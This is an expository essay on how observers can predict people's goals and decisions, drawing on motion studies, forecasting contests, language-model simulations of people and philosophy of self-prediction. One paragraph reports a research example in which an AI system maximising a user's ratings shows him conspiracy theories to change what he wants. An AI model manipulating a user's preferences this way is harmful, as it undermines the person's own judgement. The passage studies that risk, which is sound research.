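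Ansuini and colleagues argue that Jekyll and Hyde would grasp the scalpel differently, because an intention shapes the whole movement from the start. Their evidence supports this for pouring and passing. But someone about to pour needs a grip that lets them tilt the bottle, so the next physical step affects the grasp. Pacherie (2005), in *Perceiving intentions*, notes that people choose grips that will spare them an awkward hand position later. Jekyll and Hyde might make the same first cut, and then the next step would not require different grips. The experiments with partners and opponents suggest that social purposes can also affect a movement, perhaps through its speed or care, but they fall far short of showing that every purpose affects movement.

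Pacherie argues more narrowly that an observer can directly perceive the plans that guide a movement while it is under way, and only the most basic of these. On her account, an observer might see that a hand is reaching to grasp rather than to hit, because the two movements follow different courses, without seeing why the person wants the object. This fits the evidence better than either the claim that movement reveals nothing about intention or the claim that it reveals a motive like Hyde's.

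### What the surroundings add

Most real observers also see the person's surroundings. Ansuini and colleagues cite an example from Kilner and others, in which a man in the street suddenly waves his arm. He could be hailing a taxi or swatting a wasp, and a taxi coming down the road would make the first more likely. In the terms used earlier, the surroundings supply the prior and the movement supplies the likelihood.

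Suppose people are twice as likely to reach for a cup in a certain way when they mean to clear it away as when they mean to drink from it. If the cup is full and the observer's prior probability of drinking is 0.95, seeing this reach lowers that probability only to 0.90. If the cup is half full and the prior is 0.60, the reach lowers the probability to 0.43, and the observer's best guess changes from drinking to clearing away.

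People seem to use both context and movement to judge an intention. *Predicting intentions*, a small preliminary study based on viewers' reports, showed people someone reaching for a cup either to drink from it or to clear the table. When the cup was full or half full, viewers tended to see an intention to drink, whichever the person intended. When it was almost empty, they became sensitive to differences in the movement.

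Ansuini and colleagues suggest that movement matters more than context, so Dr Watson could recognise Hyde even in an operating theatre. The cup study suggests that context matters more for ordinary reaches. In a brain-imaging experiment that Ansuini and colleagues describe, Kaplan and Iacoboni found that activity in a premotor area was higher when the grip type and the setting suggested the same purpose. The brain therefore appears to combine movement and context, but activity in one area doesn't show how much weight each gets.

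### Aim and result

Accurate tracking of a movement can allow good predictions of its outcome. Surendran and Wagner describe a study by Maselli and colleagues, who recorded people throwing a ball overarm with a 16-camera motion-capture system. For most throwers, the researchers could predict the region where the ball would land as early as 400 to 500 milliseconds before it left the hand. They could also predict which of four targets it would hit with 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. If the errors were spread evenly across the other three targets, these predictions provided about 0.96 of the 2 bits of information needed to identify the target.

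But Maselli and colleagues predicted where the ball would go, which is not always where the thrower is aiming. Surendran and Wagner told ten people which of nine squares to aim at and recorded 1,227 throws. The ball missed the intended square in 47 per cent of throws and the whole grid in 16 per cent. The most accurate thrower hit the intended square 74 per cent of the time and the least accurate 26 per cent. An observer who predicted every landing point perfectly and assumed it was the goal would have been wrong about the goal almost half the time. Several earlier studies had avoided this problem by leaving out the throws that missed.

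Surendran and Wagner instead filmed the throwers' faces and trained a program to judge from their reactions whether a throw had gone wrong. Combining these judgements with a record of which squares people tend to hit when aiming at other squares helps identify the intended target, but only after the ball has landed.

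## Forecasting goals that the agent does not yet have

The methods described so far rely on traces that a goal or decision has already left in the agent's movements or brain. If the walker will want to see a film next month but has not thought of it yet, this morning's footsteps contain no trace of that goal, so the observer has to predict how it will arise. This differs from detecting a switch between goals on a known list, which an earlier section covered.

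How hard it is to forecast a new goal depends on where the goal comes from. The walker may adopt it as a means to something they already want, such as catching a bus to the library when it rains. Experience may change what the walker wants, as when someone tries coffee for the first time and likes it. The walker may also pick arbitrarily, as when the café has two equally good tables free.

### New means to an old end

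A goal that serves an existing one is usually the easiest to forecast. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the walker will still want to go to the library tomorrow, a 30 per cent chance of rain, and an 80 per cent chance that they will take the bus if they are going and it rains. If wanting to go doesn't depend on the weather, the chance that they will set out to catch a bus in the rain is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 22 per cent. If it does rain, the chance rises to 72 per cent, so most of the uncertainty is about the weather.

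The observer also has to know which means the agent will choose, and that is difficult if the agent plans better than the observer does. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, illustrates this with IBM's chess program Deep Blue. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making them. A weaker player therefore can't predict all the moves, but can still predict that Deep Blue will win. The name refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he couldn't write a story about a person of superhuman intelligence.

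An observer with an even chance of guessing each of forty chess moves would have less than one chance in a trillion of guessing them all, yet might be almost certain who will win. This confidence can't come from the probabilities of the individual moves. Arbital describes a hypothetical player called RandomBlue, which draws each move at random from the observer's own probabilities for Deep Blue. The observer's predictions for the next move are the same for both players, but the observer expects to beat RandomBlue and lose to Deep Blue. A surprising move by Deep Blue probably has a strength that the observer missed, while the same move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

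Goal recognisers that work out costs with their own planner can go wrong when the agent knows something the observer doesn't. For example, if a walker heads for a shortcut that the observer doesn't know about, the first step looks wasteful and counts as evidence against the walker's true goal.

Arbital notes that the argument may fail in a domain so simple that the observer already knows the best play, such as noughts and crosses. The argument also requires the agent to be good enough to overcome whatever stands in its way. If Deep Blue played a copy of itself, an observer could not predict the moves or the winner.

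An observer may be able to predict an agent's means without knowing its end. In Arbital's example, an engineer could recognise superconducting cables in an alien machine as an efficient way of moving electrical power without knowing what the power was for. Someone who knows nothing about a stranger's ambitions can likewise guess that the stranger will want money at some point. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky compares this kind of uncertainty to that in the study of natural selection, where nobody can predict the exact form of the next organism.

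### Experience that changes what the agent wants

If the agent's basic wants change, knowing the old ones may not help. The philosopher L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about people who face such a change themselves. In her best-known example, someone has the chance to become a vampire. Friends who have done it say they love it, but no human can know what it is like, and becoming a vampire would change what the person cares about. Paul thinks that having a first child is similar. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

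1. To choose rationally in the usual way, a person compares how good each option would be for them.
2. How good parenthood would be depends partly on what it would be like for that person.
3. Nobody can know this before becoming a parent.
4. Parenthood may also change the person's preferences, so it is unclear whether the old or the new ones should decide.

Paul concludes that people can't make such choices in the usual way, and suggests they ask instead whether they want to discover who they would become. Elizabeth Harman replied that other people's testimony can tell someone how good an experience is likely to be, even if it can't convey what the experience is like. Richard Pettigrew proposed treating the unknown value as one more uncertainty and using evidence from people who have had the experience. Paul answers that an average across other people may not fit the individual, and that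 relying on it means setting aside one's own point of view.

These replies work better for an outside observer than for the person choosing. The observer can predict what a new parent will want without knowing what parenthood feels like. If 80 of 100 similar people wanted shorter working hours after having a child, 80 per cent is a sensible estimate of the chance that the next one will too. But this assumes that the next person resembles the first 100, who may all have been keen to have children.

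Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe changing wants formally. They add a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person judges outcomes. Each value of θ has its own reward function. A transition function gives the probability of the next situation and the next cognitive state:

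T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

In their model, a_t is the action of an AI system that interacts with the person. An observer who knew T could forecast the person's wants by calculating the probabilities one step at a time. The framework doesn't say how to learn T, and an observer may infer the wrong T from a short record. Suppose that 10 per cent of people who don't care for coffee start to like it after one visit to the café. Data from first visits fit two explanations equally well. Every visit may give everyone a 10 per cent chance of acquiring the taste, in which case 65 per cent will have it after ten visits. Or one person in ten may be susceptible and acquire it at once, in which case the figure will still be 10 per cent after ten visits.

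A forecast of a person's future wants also depends on what the AI system does. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he rates being shown them at −100, but after exposure he rates it at 100. If the system maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, it will show him the theories whenever it has at least three steps. Carroll and colleagues measure influence against how a person's wants would develop if the system did nothing, which they call the natural reward evolution. Even a perfect forecast of Bob's wants would not show which of them the system should serve. The paper compares eight rules for deciding this, and each either risks rewarding influence that people wouldn't want or makes the system too cautious to be useful.

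Behaviour can also change while the reward function stays the same, because the agent is still learning how to get what it wants. Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, use such changes to infer the reward. They assume that after each action the agent updates the adjustable numbers w in its policy π by the rule

w_{t+1} = w_t + αγᵗ R(s_{t+1}) ∇ ln π(a_t | s_t, w_t)

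The last term, the gradient, is the direction in which w must move to make the action just taken more likely. The reward and the learning rate α both scale the move. Suppose a policy has a single adjustable number and there is no discounting. If that number rises by 0.05 when the gradient is 0.5 and α is 0.01, the reward must have been 10. An observer who believed that α was 0.02 would infer a reward of 5.

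The observer can't see w, so Sivakumar and colleagues group consecutive runs into bundles and fit a policy to each. Bigger bundles provide more data but mix older behaviour with newer. The method assumes that the observer knows the update rule and the learning rate, that the rate is small, and that every state and action is visible. Those assumptions can hold for a program, and the researchers tested the method on simulated agents learning to navigate. The assumption of a small learning rate may not hold for people, who can change their behaviour overnight in response to one piece of information. A later section covers the goals that AI systems acquire in training.

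An observer may not know whether an agent is acquiring a new goal or learning how to satisfy one it already has. If the walker goes to the café more often each month, they may be discovering that it serves what they always liked or acquiring a taste for coffee. One test is to tell a similar newcomer exactly what the café offers. If the newcomer already has the taste, they should start going regularly at once.

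### Picking between equals

Bratman pointed out that an agent's desires can leave several options equally attractive. In a 1977 paper, Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called selecting one of these options "picking", as opposed to "choosing". If a shopper picks at random from ten identical tins of soup, an observer has a one in ten chance of guessing the right tin, however well they know the shopper.

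The total for many shoppers is much easier to predict than one shopper's choice. If 1,000 shoppers a day each pick at random from a row of ten tins, any given position in the row will get between about 80 and 120 picks on 19 days out of 20. Real shoppers may favour the nearest tin, and an observer could learn that habit from past sales, but the prediction would then be based on the habit and not on what the shoppers want.

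An agent's behaviour is easier to predict once it has chosen a goal. In the restaurant experiments, most people kept to their first destination even after a push had made the other one closer. So an observer who couldn't have forecast the choice may still be able to forecast what the agent will do over the next few minutes.

### Goals missing from the list

Under Bayes' rule, a goal that isn't on the observer's list of possible goals in effect has a prior probability of zero, and no evidence can raise that probability. This is a particular problem for forecasts, because some future goals don't exist when the observer writes the list. For example, nobody in 1970 could have listed charging a mobile phone as a goal.

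An observer can add a catch-all hypothesis, "something else", but has to decide how someone with an unknown goal would behave. The simplest assumption is that each direction is equally likely, so every step has a probability of 0.25. Suppose the walker has just passed the café and reached (0,7), and the observer gives the café a probability of 0.99 and "something else" 0.01. With β = 1, a café-goer would step away from the café with a probability of about 0.10, so each further step north multiplies the odds of "something else" by about 2.6. After five more steps, "something else" has a probability of 0.55 and is more likely than the café, but the walker is already at (0,12), the door of the unlisted cinema from the earlier example.

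The warning may therefore come too late, and the catch-all can't help predict the next step. Making the catch-all more flexible doesn't help either. If an observer assumes that people with other goals always do whatever they turn out to do, the catch-all fits any behaviour perfectly, like Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate explanations, and the observer will always favour it over the alternatives.

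Past behaviour can suggest a prior for the catch-all. I. J. Good, developing an idea of Alan Turing's, estimated the chance of seeing something new as the share of past observations that were of things seen exactly once. If 4 of the walker's last 100 trips were to places they visited only once, there is about a 4 per cent chance that the next trip will be to somewhere new. This assumes that the walker explores at a steady rate, so the estimate will fail when they move to another city or have a child.

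### How far stated intentions predict action

People often know their plans before anyone else can see them. In *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, Sheeran and Webb (2016) report an average correlation of 0.53 between people's stated intentions and their later behaviour across 422 studies. Prestwich (2015) reports that there were 82,107 participants and that intentions accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in behaviour, which is the square of the 0.53 correlation.

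To see what such correlations are worth, suppose an observer has to guess whether each person will do more or less of something than the typical person. Guessing at random would be right half the time. If intentions and behaviour both follow bell curves, the observer can do this well by using stated intentions:

| Intentions | Correlation with behaviour | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Stable intentions to exercise | 0.60 | 70% |
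| Average of the 422 studies | 0.53 | 68% |
| Unstable intentions to exercise | 0.27 | 59% |

The figures for exercise come from seven studies reviewed in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (Conner and Norman, 2022). Other reviews cited there found that intentions explain only 18 to 23 per cent of the variation in behaviour. Intentions and people's sense of control over their behaviour together explained 31 per cent of the variation when people reported their own behaviour, but 20 per cent when researchers measured it objectively. So some of the apparent success in predicting behaviour probably reflects consistency between what people said they intended and what they said they did.

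Strengthening people's intentions changes their behaviour less than the correlation between intentions and behaviour suggests. *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experiments that had strengthened people's intentions. On average, intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations, and behaviour changed by 0.36 as a result. An observer can still use intentions to predict what people will do, whatever causes the behaviour. But someone who persuades a friend to form an intention to exercise should expect the friend to exercise less than a person who formed the same intention unprompted.

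Sheeran and Webb attribute most of the gap between intentions and behaviour to people who intend to act and don't. Some of them forget. In one experiment, 8 per cent of healthy young adults forgot an intended action after a five-second delay, and 24 per cent did when their attention was divided.

A little experience with an activity makes a person's intentions more stable, and so better predictors of what they will do. With a lot of experience, a familiar time and place can trigger the action without any intention, and stated intentions then predict behaviour less well. For a long-standing habit, past behaviour is the better guide. For a new activity, an observer has no past behaviour to go on, and a beginner's intention may not be stable yet.

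These studies ask people what they intend, but many computer systems that claim to estimate intentions are built without asking. Hung, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Discontent with Intent Estimation In-the-Wild*, object that researchers usually label people's intentions according to what happened next. If two people reach for the same apple, the one who fails to get it is labelled as not having wanted it. A program trained on such labels learns to predict outcomes, so it would miss the intention of a woman who wanted to speak at a meeting but never got the chance.

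### People's forecasts of themselves

People can also be wrong about what they themselves will want in the future. Sheeran and Webb describe research in which students underestimated how long their coursework would take. They also describe work showing that people who set goals while calm or well fed don't allow for how they will feel when agitated or hungry.

Over longer periods, people seem to underestimate how much they will change. In a 2013 study, Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson asked more than 19,000 adults either how much their personality, values and tastes had changed in the past decade or how much they would change in the next. At almost every age, those looking back reported more change than people of the same age predicted. People said they would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 for a concert next week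 by the band that was their favourite ten years ago. Part of the difference may come from people exaggerating how much they have changed. An observer who has watched many people grow older may still forecast someone's tastes better than that person can.

### Predicting what happens to individuals

The best-known test of long-range prediction is the Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020). The data covered 4,242 American families from a child's birth to age nine, with 12,942 variables per family. Teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted, and whether a parent or other carer had lost a job. They could train their models on the outcomes of half the families, and the organisers scored the predictions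 on families whose outcomes the teams hadn't seen.

The measure was R², which is 0 for guessing the average for everyone and 1 for perfect prediction. The best of 160 teams reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error is about 11 per cent smaller than from guessing the average. A simple model with four variables, three about the mother at the child's birth and one related to the outcome at age nine, did almost as well as the best entries. The teams' predictions were much closer to each other than to the truth, so a cleverer algorithm would probably not have helped much.

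Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to find out why. They split the expected squared error into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

Prediction error has two parts. The first is how much outcomes differ among people with identical records, and the second is how far the model's prediction is from the average outcome for people with that record. A better model can reduce only the second. One boy, Charles, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but reported 1.75. He attended an online school and had moved that term from the dining room to the basement, where he played video games. A record from age nine could not have included this move, but a visit that autumn would have revealed it.

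*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar contest with a shorter horizon and an outcome that people often plan. In it, 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years, using either a detailed survey or government registers covering the whole population. The score, F1, combines the share of predicted births that happened with the share of actual births that the model predicted, and a perfect score is 1.

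| Method | Survey | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| Basic demographic facts | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Stated intentions alone | 0.64 | Not recorded |
| Best model | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.86–0.94 | 0.88–0.96 |

The best survey model was right about 91 per cent of the people it expected to have a child, but it missed a third of those who did. Only 38 per cent of the survey models beat a formula based solely on people's stated intentions. Models trained on register data from about 4 million people predicted less accurately than the survey models, even when Sivak and colleagues compared the best model of each kind on the same people. The registers don't record what people want. The exact size of the survey's advantage is uncertain because births are more common in the survey sample, which raises the survey models' F1 scores, and the test group had only 395 people.

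Sivak and colleagues estimated the upper limit on predictive accuracy by simulating people who always act on a fixed intention and whose outcomes vary only through chance in conception, pregnancy and contraception. Real people change their minds, so the true limit may be lower.

Both contests predicted outcomes, which are a poor proxy for goals. People don't aim to be evicted, and a couple who try for a baby for three years without success have had the same goal throughout. The low scores are therefore better evidence that lives are hard to predict than that goals are. Negative intentions predicted outcomes well in the Dutch survey, where only 12 of the 337 women who had partners and didn't expect another child went on to have one.

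### Simulating particular people

Another way to forecast how a person will respond is to have a language model imitate them. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The simulated people matched the participants' answers to a standard social survey 85 per cent as well as the participants matched their own answers when they retook it two weeks later. Most of the survey's questions concern settled attitudes, and the figure for economic games was lower, at 66 per cent.

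Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) built simulated versions of real survey participants and compared the two in 19 new studies. The average correlation between a person's answers and their simulation's was only about 0.2. Predictions can be accurate even when this correlation is low, because people often give the same answer. If 90 per cent of people answer yes to a question, a program that always answers yes will be 90 per cent accurate without using any information about individuals.

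In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) made a more general attempt by training a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 on the choices of participants in 160 psychological experiments, written out as text. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) reports that the resulting model matched human behaviour better than both the original Llama and existing cognitive models, including on tasks outside its training data.

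Such scores can hide a model's failure to predict changes in behaviour. In a typical test, the model sees a participant's choices so far and predicts the next one. If people repeat their last choice 80 per cent of the time, a program that always predicts a repeat will be right 80 per cent of the time. But it will miss every change that a real person makes, and if it has to play by itself, it will never change its choice.

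*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found that Centaur predicted people's choices well on tasks it had trained on, but didn't reliably behave like a person when it played by itself. In a task where the better option changed partway through, some runs never adapted. In a card-sorting task that wasn't in the training data, where participants have to notice that the rule has changed, Centaur kept applying the old rule too often. A model built for that task was better than Centaur at predicting people's choices and at behaving like them.

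Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models behaviour without proposing any mechanism of cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether similar behaviour is evidence of similar underlying processes. According to *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026), Centaur never takes part in an experiment and only continues a story about someone who does. An observer who wants to know a participant's next choice could accept all this and still use Centaur. The objection matters more when circumstances change, because a continuation learned from old stories may no longer fit, as with behaviour cloning when a fence blocks the walker's usual route. Experimenters also usually tell participants what to aim for, so a model could predict every choice in a laboratory task and still be unable to predict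 what participants will want when they leave.

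## The observer's prediction and the agent's own decision

People often misjudge what they will do, but their ability to decide gives them an advantage over anyone watching them. Suppose the walker says at breakfast that they are going to the library today. An observer who has watched the walker for a year might say the same thing that morning, but as a prediction, whereas the walker is announcing a decision. Philosophers disagree about how much this difference matters, and some think people can't predict a choice while they are still making it.

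The observer could also tell the walker the prediction. The walker might then go to the café to prove the observer wrong, or go to the library because the idea now sounds appealing. A revealed prediction, which the agent learns of before acting, can change the behaviour it describes.

### Predicting and deciding

In her 1957 book *Intention*, Elizabeth Anscombe compared "I'm going to be sick" with "I'm going to take a walk". The first statement is based on signs the speaker has noticed, while the second is usually based on a reason for walking rather than on evidence that the speaker will walk.

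Anscombe also imagined a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But if butter is on the man's list and he picks up margarine, he has made a mistake in his shopping. If the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in the detective's list. However accurate detectives become, they are still supposed to record what the shopper buys, whereas the shopper is supposed to buy what is on his list.

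The philosopher Stuart Hampshire argued that people can't know what they will decide before they decide it. As Oldenquist (1967) explains the reasoning in *Self-Prediction*, if I already know what I will try to do tomorrow, then either I have already decided or I believe that it isn't up to me, so I have nothing left to decide. Oldenquist doubts that deciding brings the kind of knowledge this argument needs. A person who has decided to go to the library may still falter, change their mind or die on the way, so even after deciding, they don't know what will happen. It is then unclear what knowledge they must have lacked before deciding.

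Defenders of Hampshire's view can explain away most apparent counterexamples. If someone claims to know what they will decide next week, perhaps they have already decided or are only guessing. These explanations are often right, but a defender who always relies on one comes close to making the view true by definition.

### Betting on one's own choice

Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn defended a related thesis about probabilities, which Levi summed up as "deliberation crowds out prediction". Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two versions. On the weak version, a person choosing between options never assigns any of them a probability of 0 or 1. On the strong version, the person assigns them no probabilities at all. Levi applies the strong version only to the choice a person is making now, so the walker can still assign probabilities to what they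 will do next month.

The main argument for the strong version assumes that people's probabilities can be read from the bets they would accept. Someone who thinks a coin is fair should pay up to 50 for a ticket that pays 100 if the coin lands heads, and up to 5 for a ticket that pays 10. The highest price they should pay, divided by the prize, is their probability of heads.

Now suppose the walker prefers the library to the café by a margin of 4, and someone sells tickets that pay out if the walker goes to the café.

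| Price | Prize | Price divided by prize | Net gain if the walker goes to the café | Worth buying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 0.67 | 5 | Yes |
| 4 | 6 | 0.67 | 2 | No |
| 90 | 100 | 0.90 | 10 | Yes |

The walker should buy a ticket and go to the café whenever the net gain is more than 4. This holds whatever the ratio of price to prize, which was supposed to reveal the walker's probability of going to the café. Spohn infers that the walker has no such probability.

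Rabinowicz replies that buying a ticket isn't the same as deciding to go. A walker who pays 90 and then goes to the library has lost 90. The net gain alone justifies buying the ticket only if the walker is certain that they will go to the café once they hold it. But even the weak version of the thesis rules out that certainty.

The argument does not need certainty if it assumes only that holding a ticket makes the walker more likely to go to the café. Offering the ticket then changes the probability it was meant to measure. But the same is true of a ticket on what the walker will do next month, and Levi accepts that people have probabilities for their later choices.

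Levi's own argument treats the bet and the trip as a single choice. If the library is the better option, the walker loses nothing by buying a bet on the library that costs as much as it pays and then going there. Accepting that price corresponds to a probability of 1 for the library and 0 for the café. But Levi thinks that an option with a probability of 0 isn't open to the person, so there would never be a bad option for the principles of rational choice to rule out. He avoids this result by denying that the walker has probabilities for the two options.

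Rabinowicz answers that people can be willing to do two things together without being willing to do each alone. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may want to swerve and accelerate, but won't want to accelerate if there is some chance of failing to swerve. Likewise, the walker's willingness to buy the ticket and go to the library doesn't show what they would pay for the ticket by itself.

In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi responded that neither he nor Spohn calls betting rates on one's own options incoherent unless certain other assumptions hold. He says they both argue that such probabilities play no useful role in deliberation. This claim is easier to accept than the charge of incoherence, but it isn't a reason to think that people lack such probabilities.

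James Joyce explains how the probabilities can be both harmless and unused. *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, an essay on the dispute, quotes his formula for the expected value of an act A:

Exp(A) = Σ P(S ‖ A) u(A, S)

The sum runs over the possible states of the world S. P(S ‖ A) is the probability of S if the person does A, and u(A, S) is how good the result would be. The probability of A doesn't appear, so a person can assign a probability to doing A without treating it as a reason to do A. The essay points out that people who enjoy defying predictions are an exception, because they do have a reason to consider what they are likely to do.

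In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek argues that the strong version has absurd consequences. Someone choosing a wine can surely judge that they are more likely to have red wine than red wine followed by port, and more likely to have either than a glass of petrol. The strong version can also rule out probabilities for other people's behaviour. If a man knows that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq on holiday, he can't have a probability for her worrying while he is choosing between Iraq and Italy. And if he had a probability for each destination last week, he must lose it when he starts deliberating and regain it when he stops, although he has learned nothing new.

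Hájek also thinks that Levi credits rational people with too much certainty. They may doubt that they will choose rationally, and may need time to work out which option is best. Until they have worked it out, the worse options remain possible as far as they know.

These objections are hard to answer if the thesis is about what people can believe. In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price propose a valid core for the thesis and attribute some of the dispute to terminology. Hájek reports an earlier suggestion by Price that deliberating people may keep their probabilities but disconnect them from the choice, as a clutch disconnects an engine from the wheels. Hájek regards this as a retreat, because people would still have those probabilities while deliberating.

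### Being certain before deciding

In the draft paper *Prediction and Decision*, Pamela Hieronymi (2026) rejects the idea that people predict from one standpoint and decide from another. She thinks prediction and decision differ in the questions they answer and the reasons that bear on them. Before a match, a player may ask *whether they will lose*, and the relevant reasons are evidence, such as how good the opponent is. The player may also ask *whether to lose*, and then the relevant reasons are whatever counts in favour of losing, such as saving strength for another match. The player could come to expect defeat by answering either question. Only the player can settle the second question, though a spectator can also ask the first.

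An agent can have any amount of evidence that it will do something without having decided to do it. In one of Hieronymi's examples, neuroscientists put a chip in a volunteer's brain that controls her thoughts. They tell her that they will send her for a walk at lunchtime, and she believes them. For the walk to be intentional, she must still decide at lunchtime to take it, and she will do so because something makes walking attractive.

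Hieronymi denies that this makes certainty an obstacle to deciding. Suppose your best friend is sure that you will adopt a certain child, and you trust your friend enough to be sure too. You haven't decided, because you don't yet see the reasons the way your friend expects you to. As you come to see them, you will probably feel more confident in the prediction, and you don't have to forget it to decide.

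Hieronymi uses the example of a friend's word to answer a possible objection, that people who feel certain about what they will do have already decided. In the example, your certainty comes from trusting someone else and not from weighing the reasons yourself. This shows convincingly that people can be very confident before they decide, but it is less convincing about complete certainty, which people seldom have on someone else's word.

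Hieronymi thinks that certainty looks like an obstacle to deciding because philosophers confuse it with being unable to affect the outcome. Someone with a genetic condition may have a 30 per cent chance of developing a terminal illness, and nothing they do will change that chance. It would make no sense for them to decide whether to fall ill, even though the outcome is uncertain. The adoption still depends on your decision, despite being certain.

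Her harder cases involve people who expect to do something they think they shouldn't. Professor Procrastinate has good reason to write a review but predicts that he will put it off and never finish. Berislav Marušić discusses similar problems in *Evidence and Agency* (2015). As Hieronymi reports his view, people should treat evidence of their own weakness as evidence that the task is difficult, and plan accordingly, rather than use it to predict that they will fail. For instance, someone who resolves to stop smoking and knows that most people relapse should throw away the cigarettes and avoid smokers for a while, but needn't conclude that they will probably relapse themselves.

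Hieronymi agrees that the evidence should affect the plan, but she thinks it can also support the prediction. If the professor can't find a way to make himself write the review, the responsible course is to decline the invitation. Her view seems better when other people depend on the outcome. For an editor who needs the review by June, the professor's honest forecast is more useful than his determination.

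*Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020), by Stephen White, also allows people to take their predicted failings into account, within limits. Hieronymi retells his example of Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets and expects to betray a friend's secret sooner or later. If Pierre tells it now because he might as well enjoy the attention, he is exploiting his own weakness. But White thinks it can be acceptable for Pierre to tell it now to people who will do little harm with it, if he would otherwise let it slip where it would do much more damage. Pierre makes the same prediction in both cases, so White is objecting to how Pierre uses it in the first.

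### Why none of this stops an outsider

All these arguments are about what people can believe or conclude about their own choices while making them. A secret bet on where the walker will go doesn't give the walker a new reason to go there, so Spohn's argument doesn't apply to the bettor. In the charity experiment described earlier, the researchers could have used people's ratings to predict most of the choices that had consequences, whatever participants were entitled to believe about themselves.

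Carl Ginet tried to derive a stronger conclusion, that decisions have no causes. If he were right, nobody could predict a decision by working forwards from a complete set of causes. Oldenquist presents the argument in three steps:

1. If a decision could have causes, people could in principle use them to work out their own decisions in advance.
2. People can't know their own decisions in advance.
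3. So decisions can't have causes.

The first step fails even if the second is true. Someone else may be able to predict an event with causes even if the person deciding can't. Oldenquist sees no logical obstacle to predicting another person's decision, as long as the prediction doesn't reach that person. If the observer might tell them, the observer could make the prediction in isolation, in a dungeon or on a distant planet.

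An intention, in Bratman's sense, is a commitment to act, and only the walker can make that commitment. But an observer can know that the walker will make it, just as the detective can correctly write down "butter" without buying any.

### A forecast that can't be announced

The friend who predicted the adoption was right even after telling you the prediction. Other agents act contrary to the predictions they are told. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a green light and a red one. If someone enters the forecast "green", the box shows red, and if someone enters "red", it shows green. No forecast entered into the box can come true, even though the box works the same way every time.

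An observer who doesn't enter a forecast has no such difficulty. If Ana enters "green", Ben can privately write down "red" and be right. Ben needn't know any more than Ana, who could have privately written the same forecast. Oldenquist described a similar machine, worked by punched cards, and noted that nobody would credit it with free will.

The box seems to conflict with determinism, the view that the laws of nature and the state of the world at one time fix everything that happens later. In 1814, Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the laws and the position and movement of every particle, and so could calculate the whole future. If this intelligence had to enter its forecast into the box, either the forecast would be wrong or the box would break down. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability.

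In Michael Scriven's 1965 version, the agent has the same information as the predictor, works out what the predictor will conclude, and does the opposite, so the predictor doesn't need to announce the forecast. As Ismael points out, a predictor who calculates fast enough may get ahead of this agent. Speed doesn't help a predictor who has to announce the forecast, because the agent always receives it before acting.

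Donald MacKay had applied a similar idea to the brain in 1960. Suppose a scientist works out from someone's brain what they are about to choose. Believing the prediction would change the person's brain, so the scientist may have to adjust the prediction to allow for this. But the adjusted prediction is only guaranteed to be true if the person believes it, so MacKay argued that they wouldn't necessarily be mistaken to disbelieve it. He concluded that even if the brain works like clockwork, no prediction is guaranteed to be both right for the person to believe and wrong for them to disbelieve. The scientist can still predict the choice correctly if they keep the prediction from the person.

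Announcing a prediction can also create a problem for people who aren't trying to defy it. Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, considers Cassandra, a prophet with an excellent record. She warns a man that something he plans to do will end badly, and also predicts that he will ignore her. If he takes her advice, he proves her second prediction wrong, which damages her record and gives him less reason to take the advice. If he ignores it, her record improves and he has more reason to take it. Gaifman proposes a principle that rules out such circular reasoning in rational choice, and derives from it the kind of restriction on predicting one's own choices that Levi and Spohn defend. The principle concerns how a rational person should reason, so it wouldn't help someone predict an agent that acts out of spite.

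### Why the announcement fails

In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst reviews several attempts to explain the paradox. He credits Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers (2010) with stressing that an announced prediction is itself a physical event. An external predictor, who watches the universe from outside, can foresee what the box will do, but an embedded predictor, who is part of the universe, may set the box off by making the prediction.

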